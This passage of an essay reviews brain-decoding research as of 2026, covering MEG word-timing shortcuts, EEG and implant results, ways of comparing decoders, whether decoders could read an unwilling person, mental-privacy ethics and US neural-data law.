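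The method gives the decoder the moment at which each word begins. For every word, it cuts out the next three seconds of the recording, and a network then processes all the pieces from a sentence together. People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring pieces overlap. Suppose "the" begins at 10.00 seconds and the next word at 10.15. The first piece runs from 10.00 to 13.00 and the second from 10.15 to 13.15. They contain nearly the same stretch of recording, shifted by 0.15 seconds, and a network can find the shift by sliding one piece along the other until they match:

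d = the shift ℓ that minimises Σ [xᵢ(n + ℓ) − xᵢ₊₁(n)]²

Here xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ are the signals in the two pieces, n is the number of samples in the overlap, and d is the time from the start of one word to the start of the next. That interval is nearly the length of the first word (the correlation was 0.90). An interval of 0.15 seconds suggests "the" or "a", while 0.7 seconds makes both very unlikely. Any type of signal can be used, as long as both pieces come from the same recording.

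To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones used recordings of one person who had listened to about 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences. The decoder had to identify the 50 most common words, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. They then replaced the recordings with an artificial signal that had nothing to do with the brain or the words:

| What the network received | Words identified |
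|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, whole sentence together | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each word separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal, pieces that share no samples | 5.8% |

The shortcut also worked on recordings from 32 other people and in two other datasets. A further clue is that processing the words together had helped in all nine of the original study's datasets except the two in which people read words that all stayed on the screen for the same time.

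The fix is to decode each word separately, so that the network never receives two overlapping pieces. This lowers the score on the 50-word test from 22.3% to 9.5%, but what remains comes from the brain recording and combines much better with other evidence. Jayalath and Parker Jones averaged the results from five recordings of each word and added a large language model to favour likely sentences. They tested this on 100 short sentences a patient might need, such as requests for help or water, with a vocabulary of 92 words. The word error rate was 36.6%, compared with 74.3% for the recordings alone and 73.8% for the language model alone. The older decoder, with the same language model and five recordings, had an error rate of 79.4%, which is worse than the language model alone.

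These figures come from favorable conditions. The researchers assembled the test sentences from words that the listener had heard in other contexts, so nobody in the experiment heard or thought the sentences themselves. They gave the decoder the start of each word and the number of words. They also told the language model in its prompt that a patient was making a request to hospital staff. The error rate was 55.2% with a generic prompt and 65.6% with one recording per word instead of five.

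In November, a second team found related problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, replaced recordings with random noise, and the right word was still in the top ten of 50 candidates 63.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% for real recordings. They also found two sentence-level shortcuts. A network that receives one piece of signal per word can count the pieces, and a one-word sentence is often "yes" or "okay". A network can also use a sentence's duration to recognise one it has already processed. In a test where different people heard the same text, the phoneme error rate was 24.4% with noise and 36.2% with real brain recordings.

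When Zhang, Li and colleagues removed all three cues, brain recordings did little better than noise on two of the three datasets. The recordings kept a small advantage over noise on the third, which comes from the same series of recordings that Jayalath and Parker Jones used. The two teams therefore agree fairly well that MEG recordings contain some information about heard words, but much less than the published scores suggested.

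The Texas decoder probably doesn't have this flaw. It doesn't receive the true word times when it decodes a story, and the scanner takes an image every two seconds regardless of what the speaker is saying. The decoder gets its timing from the model that estimates the number of words from activity in the auditory cortex. If fast speech helps it guess the text, it has learned the speed from brain activity, which is legitimate. Jayalath and Parker Jones also say this kind of leak is not an issue where the word times are unknown.

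Zhang, Li and colleagues are more cautious about fMRI in general, saying it is unknown whether similar shortcuts exist there. The risk seems greater for newer systems that go straight from scan to text, if researchers cut the scans at known word or sentence boundaries. Brain2Qwerty version 1 also used known keystroke times, so Jayalath and Parker Jones repeated their test on it. It decoded 6.8% of characters correctly from the artificial signal and 34.9% from real MEG, with chance at about 3.5%, so timing explains very little of its performance.

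In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, the MEG researchers Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) move closer to the Texas approach by aiming for meaning instead of individual words, for much the same reasons that favour it in fMRI. Their decoder estimates the meaning of a whole sentence as a list of numbers, then turns those numbers into text. It doesn't need to know where each word falls in the recording. It still takes in one sentence at a time, though, so it would be worth checking against noise with the same sentence lengths.

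### Silent reading, silent speech and watched videos

Decoders for spontaneous inner speech are hard to train and score because there is no transcript of it, and making one would require a working decoder. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, give this as their reason for training on silent reading, where the words are known and a person can read many of them.

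Researchers recorded one person's brain activity for about 49 hours with 19 dry electrodes on the scalp while the person read about 240,000 words of Sherlock Holmes stories, one word at a time. Earlier decoders of silent reading may have recognised the shape of a word on the screen, so the researchers randomly changed the font, size, colour and spacing for every word. They scored the decoder by how often it ranked the right word in its top ten among 512 word presentations from the same passage, minus the score for shuffled predictions.

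Over 576 versions of the decoder, the average gain was 6.7 percentage points. Every version did better than chance, but the gain is small for 49 hours of recording. It extended to fairly rare words and kept growing as the researchers added data. When they removed the electrodes at the back of the head, nearest the visual areas, the gain fell by about a third, so the decoder was probably still using some information about how the words looked. All these versions used half-second pieces of signal, and each word stayed on the screen for at least half a second, so the pieces didn't overlap and the word-length shortcut shouldn't apply. The shortcut might apply to the best single result, 16.5 points, which used 0.9-second pieces and a network that processed many words together.

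Inner speech is much harder to detect from outside the skull. Marquardt and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Csaky and colleagues in which one person either read or silently said five words. The researchers could identify the word being read 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. For inner speech, every method they tried did essentially no better than guessing.

A larger dataset from Oxford, described in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues, 2026), gave better results. One man in an MEG machine silently said the digits from zero to nine, 12,000 times in total. A simple network identified 22.6% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. But each digit was on the screen while he said it, always in the same font and size, and he repeated it three times in the 0.75 seconds it was shown. The network may have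 used his brain's response to seeing a "7" rather than to silently saying "seven". Showing the digit first and asking for the inner speech after a blank pause would reduce this problem but make recording slower.

fMRI has produced better results with pictures in the mind than MEG has with words. In 2025 Tomoyasu Horikawa, of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, published a method called mind captioning, which writes descriptions of videos that people have watched or are recalling. Six people watched short silent clips in the scanner. For each person, Horikawa trained linear decoders to turn a scan into the numbers that a language model would use to represent a caption of the clip. The program then starts from a meaningless text and keeps replacing words, retaining the changes that bring the text's numbers closer to the decoded ones.

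The descriptions of watched clips were good enough to pick the right clip out of 100 about half the time, and those of recalled clips were less accurate. The method still worked when Horikawa left out the brain's main language regions. This bears on the dispute over whether the Texas decoder needs silent narration, because leaving out those regions should have hurt the results badly if people were simply describing the clips to themselves. The result isn't decisive, since inner speech also involves other regions, and the participants memorised and recalled short clips rather than following a train of thought.

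### What implants can do

Systems with electrodes inside the skull far outperform those that record from outside it on every task tested with both. Typing allows the closest comparison. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an implant system built around the same QWERTY keyboard that Meta's volunteers used. Its two users, one with advanced ALS (a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement) and one with a spinal cord injury, tried to move their fingers as if typing, and the system decoded the letters.

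The two participants with paralysis needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the implant. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one of them reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. Brain2Qwerty averages 39%, after ten hours of recording from people who can move their fingers normally. The result also bears on Meta's main difficulty, because it shows that people with paralysis can still produce usable typing signals, though it doesn't show whether those signals are strong enough to detect from outside the skull. Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, who was not involved, called the system "an important technical advance" in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

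Both participants used the system where they live, and speech implants had already been used outside the laboratory. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, published in 2024, describes a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech movements. When he tried to speak, the system displayed his words and read them out in a voice like the one he used to have. He used it for conversations at his own pace as well as for tests. On the second day of use, after about two hours of training data, it got 90.2% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. With more data it reached 97.5%, and it was still performing at that level more than eight months after the operation. This duration matters because implants can be hard to maintain for more than several months, as d'Ascoli and colleagues note.

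Implants have also decoded inner speech. Marquardt and colleagues summarise work by Kunz and colleagues (2025), who found that imagined speech produces a weaker version of the motor cortex activity produced by attempted speech. The two patterns were similar enough for the researchers to decode imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In 2024, Wandelt and colleagues decoded internal speech from single neurons in the supramarginal gyrus, a region further back in the brain, where reading, listening and speaking aloud produced related activity. Inner speech therefore leaves a clear enough trace in the brain for implants to decode, but MEG and EEG are limited because very little of that signal reaches the scalp.

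### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table collects the main results. Lower error rates are better, but they measure different things.

| Decoder | What the person did | Device | Data per person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2023 | Listened to stories | fMRI | 16 hours | 92 to 94% word error rate |
| Brain2Qwerty 1 (The Decoder) | Typed from memory | MEG | About 1 hour | 29% character error rate |
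| Brain2Qwerty 1 (The Decoder) | Typed from memory | EEG | About 1 hour | 65% character error rate |
| Brain2Qwerty 2 (Meta) | Typed from memory | MEG | 10 hours | 61% of words right |
| Jayalath and Parker Jones | Listened to audiobooks and podcasts | MEG | About 66 hours for training | 36.6% word error rate, 92 possible words |
| Marquardt and colleagues | Read silently | EEG | About 49 hours | 6.7 points above chance, right word in top ten |
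| Kwon and colleagues | Silently said digits they could see | MEG | About 5 hours | 22.6% right, chance 10% |
| Typing implant (Brown University) | Tried to type | Electrodes in the brain | As few as 30 sentences to calibrate | 1.6% word error rate, one user |
| *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* | Tried to speak | Electrodes in the brain | About 2 hours at first, then more | 97.5% of words right |

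Meta's announcement contrasts its 61% with "8% word accuracy from other non-invasive methods". The 8% figure corresponds to the lowest of the Texas decoder's error rates, and the news site The Decoder also cites the Texas range for comparison. But the Texas volunteers lay still and listened to stories, and their decoder was designed to produce a paraphrase, while Meta's volunteers made a separate finger movement for every letter to be decoded.

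The vocabulary matters just as much. In the test with 92 words, the language model had a word error rate of 73.8% without any brain data. This is lower than the Texas decoder's rate with a scanner and 16 hours of training, but the two tasks were very different. The language model had only to choose among 92 words, and it was given the number of words to produce and the fact that a patient was speaking. The Texas decoder had to decode a ten-minute story that could be about anything. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which sets out a shared test for MEG decoders, gives the choice of vocabulary as a key reason why results in this field are hard to compare.

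Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose a measure that takes vocabulary into account. They multiply two quantities:

information per intended word = C × I

C is the probability that a word the person wants to say is in the decoder's vocabulary, and I is the number of bits the decoder conveys when it is. Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words. A decoder with 50 of them in its vocabulary that never makes a mistake conveys log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, for each of those 50 words, but C is only 0.05, so multiplying the two gives 0.28 bits. A decoder with all 1,000 words that is right half the time conveys 3.98 bits. The first decoder would score higher on ordinary accuracy, 100% to 50%.

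They then estimated what share of the information in everyday spoken English each system can convey. The 2024 speech implant reached 93.7%. A 2021 implant with a 50-word vocabulary reached 4.7%, but 30.7% when the target was the small set of core words used in communication aids. The Texas decoder reached 3.6%, and the best MEG result for heard speech was 2.4%.

Even this comparison needs correction. The 2.4% comes from the decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues, run in the way that reveals word lengths, so much of that score may not come from brain activity. Jayalath and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure does not count paraphrases as correct, which puts the Texas decoder at a disadvantage. Neither correction would close the gap to the best implants. Among non-invasive decoders of heard speech, though, the 2023 Texas system looks stronger than it did before the events of 2026, because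 the scores of its faster rivals have fallen.

### Getting out of the scanner room

None of the better non-invasive results came from a device a patient could use at home. An MRI scanner is a large magnet that needs its own room. A standard MEG machine uses superconducting sensors in an insulated vessel and needs a magnetically shielded room. Each typically costs more than a million dollars, and both require the person to keep their head still.

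MEG scanners may become smaller, because newer sensors, called optically pumped magnetometers, work at room temperature and can fit in a wearable helmet. Meta's team found that Brain2Qwerty performed nearly as well with half of its sensors, which should help, but the team hasn't yet shown the decoder working on a wearable system. The shielding would be harder to eliminate, because the brain's magnetic fields are extremely weak compared with the background. EEG is already cheap and portable, but in Meta's comparison, decoding from EEG produced more than twice as many errors as decoding from MEG.

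The Texas researchers hoped their method would also work with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses equipment that fits on a cap. The equipment shines light through the scalp and measures how much comes back, which depends on the blood in the outer layer of the brain. When the 2023 paper came out, Huth told the university's press office that fNIRS measures the same kind of signal as fMRI, so the approach should carry over, at a lower resolution.

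The reasoning is sound for the signal itself. The slow blood response limits the timing of both methods equally, and the decoder already has ways of dealing with that. The loss of spatial detail is more serious. The Texas decoder combines 10,000 voxels, each a few millimetres across, while an fNIRS cap usually has dozens or hundreds of measuring channels, each blending the signal from a centimetre or more of tissue. Neighbouring patches of cortex can respond to quite different meanings, and a blurred measurement would average their responses together. Light also reaches only the cortex nearest the skull, not the parts deep in the folds.

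fNIRS sensors are improving, and Yang and colleagues cite a study which found that fNIRS decoding gets steadily better with more densely packed sensors and better noise removal. But more than three years after Huth's remark, nobody appears to have published an fNIRS version of the Texas decoder that produces running text. The Texas group has continued to use fMRI, including in its studies of people with aphasia.

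## Whether a decoder could read an unwilling person

Nobody can use fMRI on a person in secret, because the person has to lie still inside a large, noisy machine. But a government could pressure someone into a scanner, and a future decoder might not need a scanner. Tang and colleagues therefore tested in 2023 whether their decoder would work on people who had not trained it, and whether people who had trained it could stop it from working.

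### Using someone else's decoder

The researchers took scans of each volunteer listening to speech and decoded them with models trained on another person. These models performed "barely above chance", according to MIT Technology Review's *Brain scans can translate a person’s thoughts into words*, and UT Austin called the results unintelligible. The researchers concluded that a decoder would work only on someone who had willingly helped to train it.

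A decoder trained on one person fails on another because the fine arrangement of meanings differs from brain to brain. It predicts the wrong scan for each candidate text, so choosing the text whose predicted scan is closest to the real one doesn't help.

A decoder that performs "barely above chance" is useless for recovering sentences, but given a long enough scan, its faint signal might be enough for an interrogator to work out which of a few things somebody has in mind. The published accounts describe a test of running text only. That test is good evidence that a decoder trained on someone else's scans can't produce a transcript, but weaker evidence that it can't reveal anything.

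### Thinking about something else

To test resistance, the researchers played a story to volunteers who had trained their own decoders and asked them to think about something else. The decoder could not reproduce the story when the volunteers named and imagined animals or told themselves a different story, NIH reports. Huth told Scientific American that the output was gibberish when people told themselves another story.

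BBC Science Focus' *This machine can read your mind* lists counting as a third tactic. NIH credits only thinking of animals and telling a story, and neither source ranks the tactics. Counting might plausibly work less well, since the decoder chooses words by meaning and a string of numbers has little meaning that could interfere.

The earlier example of the wallet shows how interference could work. For three voxels, the encoding model predicted (0.8, 0.1, −0.4) if the word was "wallet" and (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) if it was "idea". Suppose the woman hears "wallet" while picturing a horse, and the horse adds (−0.6, 0.7, 0.5) to the signal. If the two responses simply add up, the scan reads (0.2, 0.8, 0.1), and the squared errors are:

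"wallet": 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.5² = 1.10

"idea": 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.06

The decoder now selects "idea", a word she neither heard nor thought. This is consistent with the same study's test with two simultaneous stories, in which the decoder followed whichever story the volunteer was attending to.

These results are encouraging, but the volunteers resisted under easy conditions. They came from the laboratory and had spent many hours in the scanner. They had a clear task and were blocking a story that the researchers had chosen. A suspect would have to block their own memories while somebody asked questions designed to bring them to mind. That could be much harder, and they might have to keep it up for hours. Someone who is ill, exhausted or very young might not manage it.

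On the other hand, an unwilling person has cruder ways to resist than a volunteer, such as moving their head, which spoils an fMRI scan and requires no understanding of the decoder.

An interrogator would also have trouble telling when resistance had worked, because the output would still be fluent and might read like a slightly odd story. A decoder that works badly could produce similar output from a cooperative person. In either case, an interrogator might mistake text generated by GPT-1 for the person's thoughts.

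### What an hour of films changes

Tang and Huth used functional alignment to transfer a decoder to a new person with only 70 minutes of scans recorded during silent films. It is therefore no longer true that a decoder "could only work for the person on whom it was trained", as NIH's summary of the 2023 study says.

The method still needs the new person to cooperate in a scanner. The alignment would probably fail if the person shut their eyes, fidgeted or spent the hour thinking about something else. A person who cooperated while watching the films could presumably still resist later by telling themselves another story, but the 2023 resistance tests used decoders trained on the volunteers' own scans, not transferred ones.

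The decoder now needs less cooperation, and of a different kind. It used to require sixteen hours of attentive listening over many sessions, which is hard to get from an unwilling person. An hour of watching cartoons is much easier to get, even from someone who doesn't realise what the scans are for. Tang and Huth note that aligning brains with silent films could make it possible to map meaning in children and in people who have trouble understanding language. There are good medical reasons to want this, but these people may also find it hard to give informed consent or to practise blocking a decoder.

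Researchers disagreed in 2023 about whether decoders would keep needing so much data from each person. According to Scientific American, Martin Schrimpf guessed that they would need less as scientists found what different brains have in common, while Huth expected more accurate models to need even more precise customisation. Both have been partly right so far, since decoders transferred from one person to another need much less of the new person's data but are less accurate than those trained on many hours of it.

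### How remote is covert mind reading?

Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist at the Vision Institute in Paris, doubted that the Texas work was approaching thought-reading. He told MIT Technology Review that an AI model "makes up sentences from vague information" about the general subject, though he could imagine uses such as inferring roughly what someone had dreamed about. Shailee Jain, one of the study's four authors, commented on another group's image-reconstruction work in Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan*, saying, "I don't think we're mind reading." She thought the technology was nowhere near being useful to patients or to people with bad intentions, but was getting better "day by day".

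The evidence since then mostly supports what they said about the present. To read someone covertly, a decoder would have to record from a distance or through something the person already wears, work without a training session, and follow unprompted thoughts. No published system does any of these. The faster non-invasive methods have also turned out to extract less information from the brain than their scores suggested.

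Those who want early protection dispute little of this. Tang told Scientific American that the decoder "can't work yet to do really nefarious things", but that he wanted policies in place before it could. He also told MIT Technology Review that "nobody's brain should be decoded without their cooperation". The Week's *Neurotechnology* reports that the bioethicist Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz of Harvard Medical School described the study as "a big wake-up call for policymakers and the public", though he said he was not calling for panic. After Horikawa's mind captioning study in 2025, Huth warned that researchers were getting closer to revealing intimate thoughts, emotions and health conditions. He told Scientific American that others could, in theory, use these for surveillance, manipulation or discrimination.

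The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long to wait before acting. The case for acting early seems stronger to me than it did in 2023, because one of the two safeguards the researchers tested that year weakened in less than two years.

Inaccurate decoders can also do harm, which is another reason for early rules. Suppose the police use one to screen 1,000 people, ten of whom know something about a crime. It correctly flags 80% of the people who know something and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. It would then flag eight of the ten and 198 of the other 990, so only about 4% of the people flagged would know anything. These figures are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem, and fluent text in the first person could make a false result persuasive.

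### Thoughts that nobody meant to share

*Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) argues that the risk depends on which brain signals a decoder uses. Many speech implants record from the motor cortex, where the brain prepares movements of the lips, tongue and larynx. Some of those neurons are only two connections away from the vocal tract, and most studies find that they are strongly active only when a person deliberately tries to speak. Signals about meaning, however, appear when somebody watches a film, listens to another person or thinks privately, so their presence doesn't show that the person wants to communicate.

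The Texas decoder uses brain signals related to meaning, and it produced text about silent films while volunteers watched them. The volunteers cooperated by lying still and watching, but they weren't trying to communicate anything. Requiring a person's cooperation therefore protects them less than requiring an intention to communicate would, because someone can agree to a scan without wanting to share everything they think during it.

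Sankaran and Chiong don't want to ban decoders of meaning. People who have lost the use of their speech-motor cortex, for instance through a stroke, may need a decoder that works from other regions. The motor cortex isn't perfectly private either, since implants can pick up inner speech there. Sankaran and Chiong want researchers to test whether a decoder trained on messages people mean to send also picks up thoughts they don't mean to share. The Texas decoder was never trained on intended messages, so its training gives no reason to think it would pick up only those.

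Promises from researchers may not calm the public, partly because the US government funded research in the 1970s into psychosurgery and electrical brain stimulation as ways of controlling urban unrest. Civil rights organisations opposed that research. Sceptics may also suspect that companies investing in decoders are aiming for a larger market, since relatively few people have severe speech disorders.

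In a reply titled *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) distinguishes decoding what a person is thinking now from inferring something lasting about them, such as a risk of depression. The inference can harm someone even if nobody decodes their thoughts. A scan recorded to decode a story might later help an insurer estimate a person's risk of disease, and blocking the decoder with animal names would not prevent that.

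Ienca also answers the objection that decoders only guess, arguing that reading a private diary takes interpretation too and is still a violation. This is a good reason not to treat Brette's criticism as reassurance, but the comparison is imperfect because a decoded text, unlike a diary, contains many words that come from a language model. Decoding may therefore both invade a person's privacy and misquote them.

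### The pictures of October 2026

The argument returned in autumn 2026 because of Brain-IT, a program from Michal Irani's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel that reconstructs pictures people have looked at. The program sorts voxels that respond to similar things into groups shared across people (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025, *Brain-IT*). A network uses these groups to predict the picture's rough layout and its content. An image generator then draws the picture from both predictions, according to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*.

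The laboratory also has a model that does the reverse, predicting the scan that viewing a picture would produce. The researchers can give it a picture that nobody has viewed in a scanner, have Brain-IT reconstruct the picture from the predicted scan, and use the errors to improve both models. This gives them far more training examples than they could collect from volunteers.

With one hour of scans from a new person, the results were about as good as those of earlier methods that used 40 hours. The science writer Avi Blizovsky (2026) points out in *חוקרי ויצמן משחזרים תמונות מפעילות מוחית* that the hour only adapts a system already trained on other people. The training recordings came from eight people who had each looked at thousands of pictures. As with the Texas decoder, a newcomer now needs far less time in the scanner because other people have already done the long sessions.

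Irani agrees that "mind reading" is a good name for the work, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ-модель, разработанная израильскими учеными, распознает по фМРТ, что видит человек* (2026). The team hopes to go on to video, sound, dreams and imagined pictures. The same report says neuroethicists fear that if someone adapted the technology to portable EEG headsets, these might extract private information without permission. Tommy Sprague, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the results "very impressive" but worried about a way to "surreptitiously extract information" about people's thoughts. His remarks come from MIT Technology Review coverage that a forum user reposted in *An AI 'Mind-Reading' Tool* (Corky, 2026).

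Blizovsky takes the opposite view of the label, because the experiments did not show that the program can read free thoughts, intentions or dreams. This seems right, since whoever runs the scanner already knows which picture is on the screen, and reconstructing it reveals no secret. An imagined or remembered picture would be private, but mind captioning was less accurate for remembered clips than for watched ones. The evidence also does not yet support the worry about headsets, because Brain-IT depends on fine detail in the visual cortex, which EEG can't record.

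The best version of the Texas decoder is far too slow for an interrogator to use in choosing the next question. A decoder that worked in seconds would remove that obstacle. *Reading Minds (Almost)*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, describes how Princeton researchers have reconstructed viewed images within seconds of the scan.

### The law in late 2026

American law protects brain recordings mainly as consumer data. Most of the states that have acted added neural data to the sensitive data covered by their existing privacy laws. *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) argues that this is not enough. Such a law can cover the scan a decoder reads but not the laboratory that made the scan.

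In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a law protecting neural data. The law gives this data extra protection only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. Decoded text reveals what someone was hearing or thinking rather than their identity, so it might not qualify even if a company produced it. The law also exempts much of the data from research on human subjects.

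California followed later that year with a broader definition, which covers information generated by measuring a person's nervous system. An fMRI scan clearly fits, and text decoded from the scan probably does too, although a lawyer could dispute whether the words that came from the language model count. But California's privacy law applies to businesses above a certain size, and it exempts biomedical studies that follow the federal rules for research on people. It therefore wouldn't cover a university study like the Texas one, though it could cover a company that sold decoding to the public.

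In 2025, Montana and Connecticut also added neural data provisions to laws aimed mainly at companies that handle consumers' data. These provisions would do little to protect a volunteer in a university scanner.

California has since turned to employers. In August, Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026) covered the state's moves to regulate neurotechnology. In November, Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, described California as breaking new ground on neural data in AI workplace surveillance. Such rules would not normally apply to a research scan. Although the Texas volunteers came from the laboratory, they were taking part in a study and their work was not being monitored.

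The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive trade practices, which can include the collection, use and sharing of neural data. That could help a customer whose headset maker lied about what it recorded, but a university study is not ordinarily a trade practice. In September 2025, three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act, which would have the FTC study neural data and recommend protections. The bill would not by itself protect decoded text.

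For the Texas volunteers, the federal rules on research with human subjects are more relevant than the consumer laws. These rules generally require an ethics review and informed consent, and would stop a federally funded laboratory from scanning someone by force. Neither set of rules was written for police interrogations. If the police forced a suspect into a scanner, an American court would have to decide whether the decoded text counted as testimony, because the Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves.

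UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025 that calls for informed consent and the protection of mental privacy. It covers research as well as commercial products, so it applies more clearly to text decoded in a research scanner than the American privacy laws do. But the recommendation is not binding, so a volunteer could not rely on it in court unless a country had written its principles into national law.
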